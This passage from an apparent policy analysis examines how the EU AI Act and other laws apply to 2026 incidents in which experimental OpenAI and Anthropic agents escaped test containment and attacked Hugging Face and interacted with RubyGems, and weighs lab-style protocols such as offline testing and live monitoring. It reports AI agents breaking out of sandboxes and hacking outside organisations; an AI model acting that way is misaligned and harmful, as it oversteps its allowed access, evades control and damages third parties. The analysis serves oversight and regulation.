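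But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI's first statement contrasts it with a "pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on the market. If so, Article 2(8) wouldn't exempt the tests of Sol. This looks like the Commission's strongest argument against OpenAI, although Sol played a smaller part in the attack than the prototype.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including companies' own testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for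 experimental agents that escape.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face would meet that condition because the company has customers in the EU. The distinction is sensible but hard to find in the Act, which depends on what a company does with its model, and harming European customers isn't the same as offering them the model.

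Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its powers don't suit this kind of accident. It can have a model withdrawn from the market, but OpenAI had already shut the prototype down. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can always say they have switched to a different model, and that the more important question is how to prevent the next incident. He suggests regulators could restrict models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

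### What other laws can do

The exemptions in the AI Act don't protect a company from other laws, but those laws have gaps too. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Laws against hacking usually punish people who meant to break in, and a court may struggle to apply one to a company whose software broke in against the company's wishes.

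The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't help much. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that a manufacturer can argue under the directive that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent that loss of control. The directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to recover its losses. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, partly because of harm that occurs during testing.

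American AI laws are clearer about where they apply but set a high threshold for harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, a duty the EU Act never states explicitly. But nobody died at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identifies the missing category as serious accidents in testing or training that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

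### What the Commission has decided so far

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that one of the requests' three topics was security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

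Virkkunen confirmed the requests again in Dublin on 14 October without naming any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an inquiry into the summer's attacks. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. These people said that the investigations could open that month or slip to January, and that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That is a stronger argument than one based on the escape itself. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission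 had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, found that either company broke the law, or fined anyone.

An earlier accident may provide a simpler case. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file a report the Act required. If a company has to report this kind of accident, the Act must apply to at least some tests. A missing report is also much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

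### Regulating the experiment

Legislators could write rules for the experiments themselves instead of stretching a product law to cover them. MacCarthy and Beier argue for this in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026). Developers can't guarantee that a model will behave as they intend or that any test environment will contain it, so they should put off dangerous experiments until they have adequate controls. But a company that waits may lose permanently to one that doesn't, so they all press ahead. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research, which would bind every company.

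The summer's accidents are a better argument for protocols than for postponing experiments, because the companies didn't take precautions that were available. OpenAI hadn't switched on monitoring for its tests, and Anthropic admits that checking for internet access beforehand would have helped. But OpenAI had tested its containment before relying on it, and the agents still got out, which suggests that a protocol should never depend on containment alone.

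Anthropic has already written something close to a protocol. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow certain practices:

- Run hacking tests without internet access by default, and check this before each evaluation.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
- Tell the model what it must not touch, as an instruction. ("You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.)
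- Monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

An inspector could check all of these, so they would be a reasonable first draft of a legal standard. At present, though, only Anthropic can enforce them on its testers, and no outsider can make Anthropic itself comply.

The main objection to heavy rules is that they would discourage the tests that reveal danger. Developers switch safeguards off to learn what the underlying model can do. If each such test required months of paperwork, they would run fewer and know less about the models they sell. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to comply with duties designed for companies such as Google. That is a good reason to exempt most academic work, but few academics run hacking tests on unreleased frontier models with safeguards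 off.

Fines could also discourage companies from looking for accidents, as they can with other bad findings. Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them, and if it hadn't, the organisations it had attacked might never have known. A law could reduce the penalty for accidents that companies report promptly, and reserve the largest fines for companies that hide accidents or skip basic containment.

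### How laboratories contain dangerous microbes

The Commission compares the Hugging Face incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is awkward for the Commission because laboratories have to follow safety rules before anything escapes. A 2009 EU directive on genetically modified micro-organisms applies to contained experiments whether or not anyone sells the result. It sorts the work into four classes by risk. Scientists can begin low-risk work with little more than a risk assessment and a notice to the authorities, but they need prior consent for the two most dangerous classes. If the class is in doubt, they normally have to use the stricter precautions. They must also report accidents immediately.

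Such rules can make research more expensive. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) examined how published research on anthrax and Ebola changed after the United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002. More scientists were publishing more papers than before, so the controls hadn't driven people out of the field. But the number of papers per dollar of funding had fallen by a factor of roughly two to five. The controls may not explain the whole decline, because the government was also spending far more on the subject, and extra money often buys less research than the first grants did.

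AI tests are harder to classify because biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they work with it, whereas developers test a new model partly to find out. A regulator could borrow the directive's rule for doubtful cases and put every hacking test of a new frontier model in the strictest class until there was evidence that a lower class would be enough. A university checking whether a chatbot gives tenants false legal advice could start without asking for permission.

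The rules would also have to settle who is responsible when two organisations share a test, as Anthropic and Irregular did. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped and infected cattle near Pirbright in England, from a site that a government-funded institute shared with a vaccine company. Investigators thought it had probably leaked from poorly maintained drains that both used. The government department that regulated the site was also a major customer of the institute, and a review recommended transferring regulation to the independent Health and Safety Executive. For the same reason, AISI shouldn't be the only body that approves the containment of its own tests.
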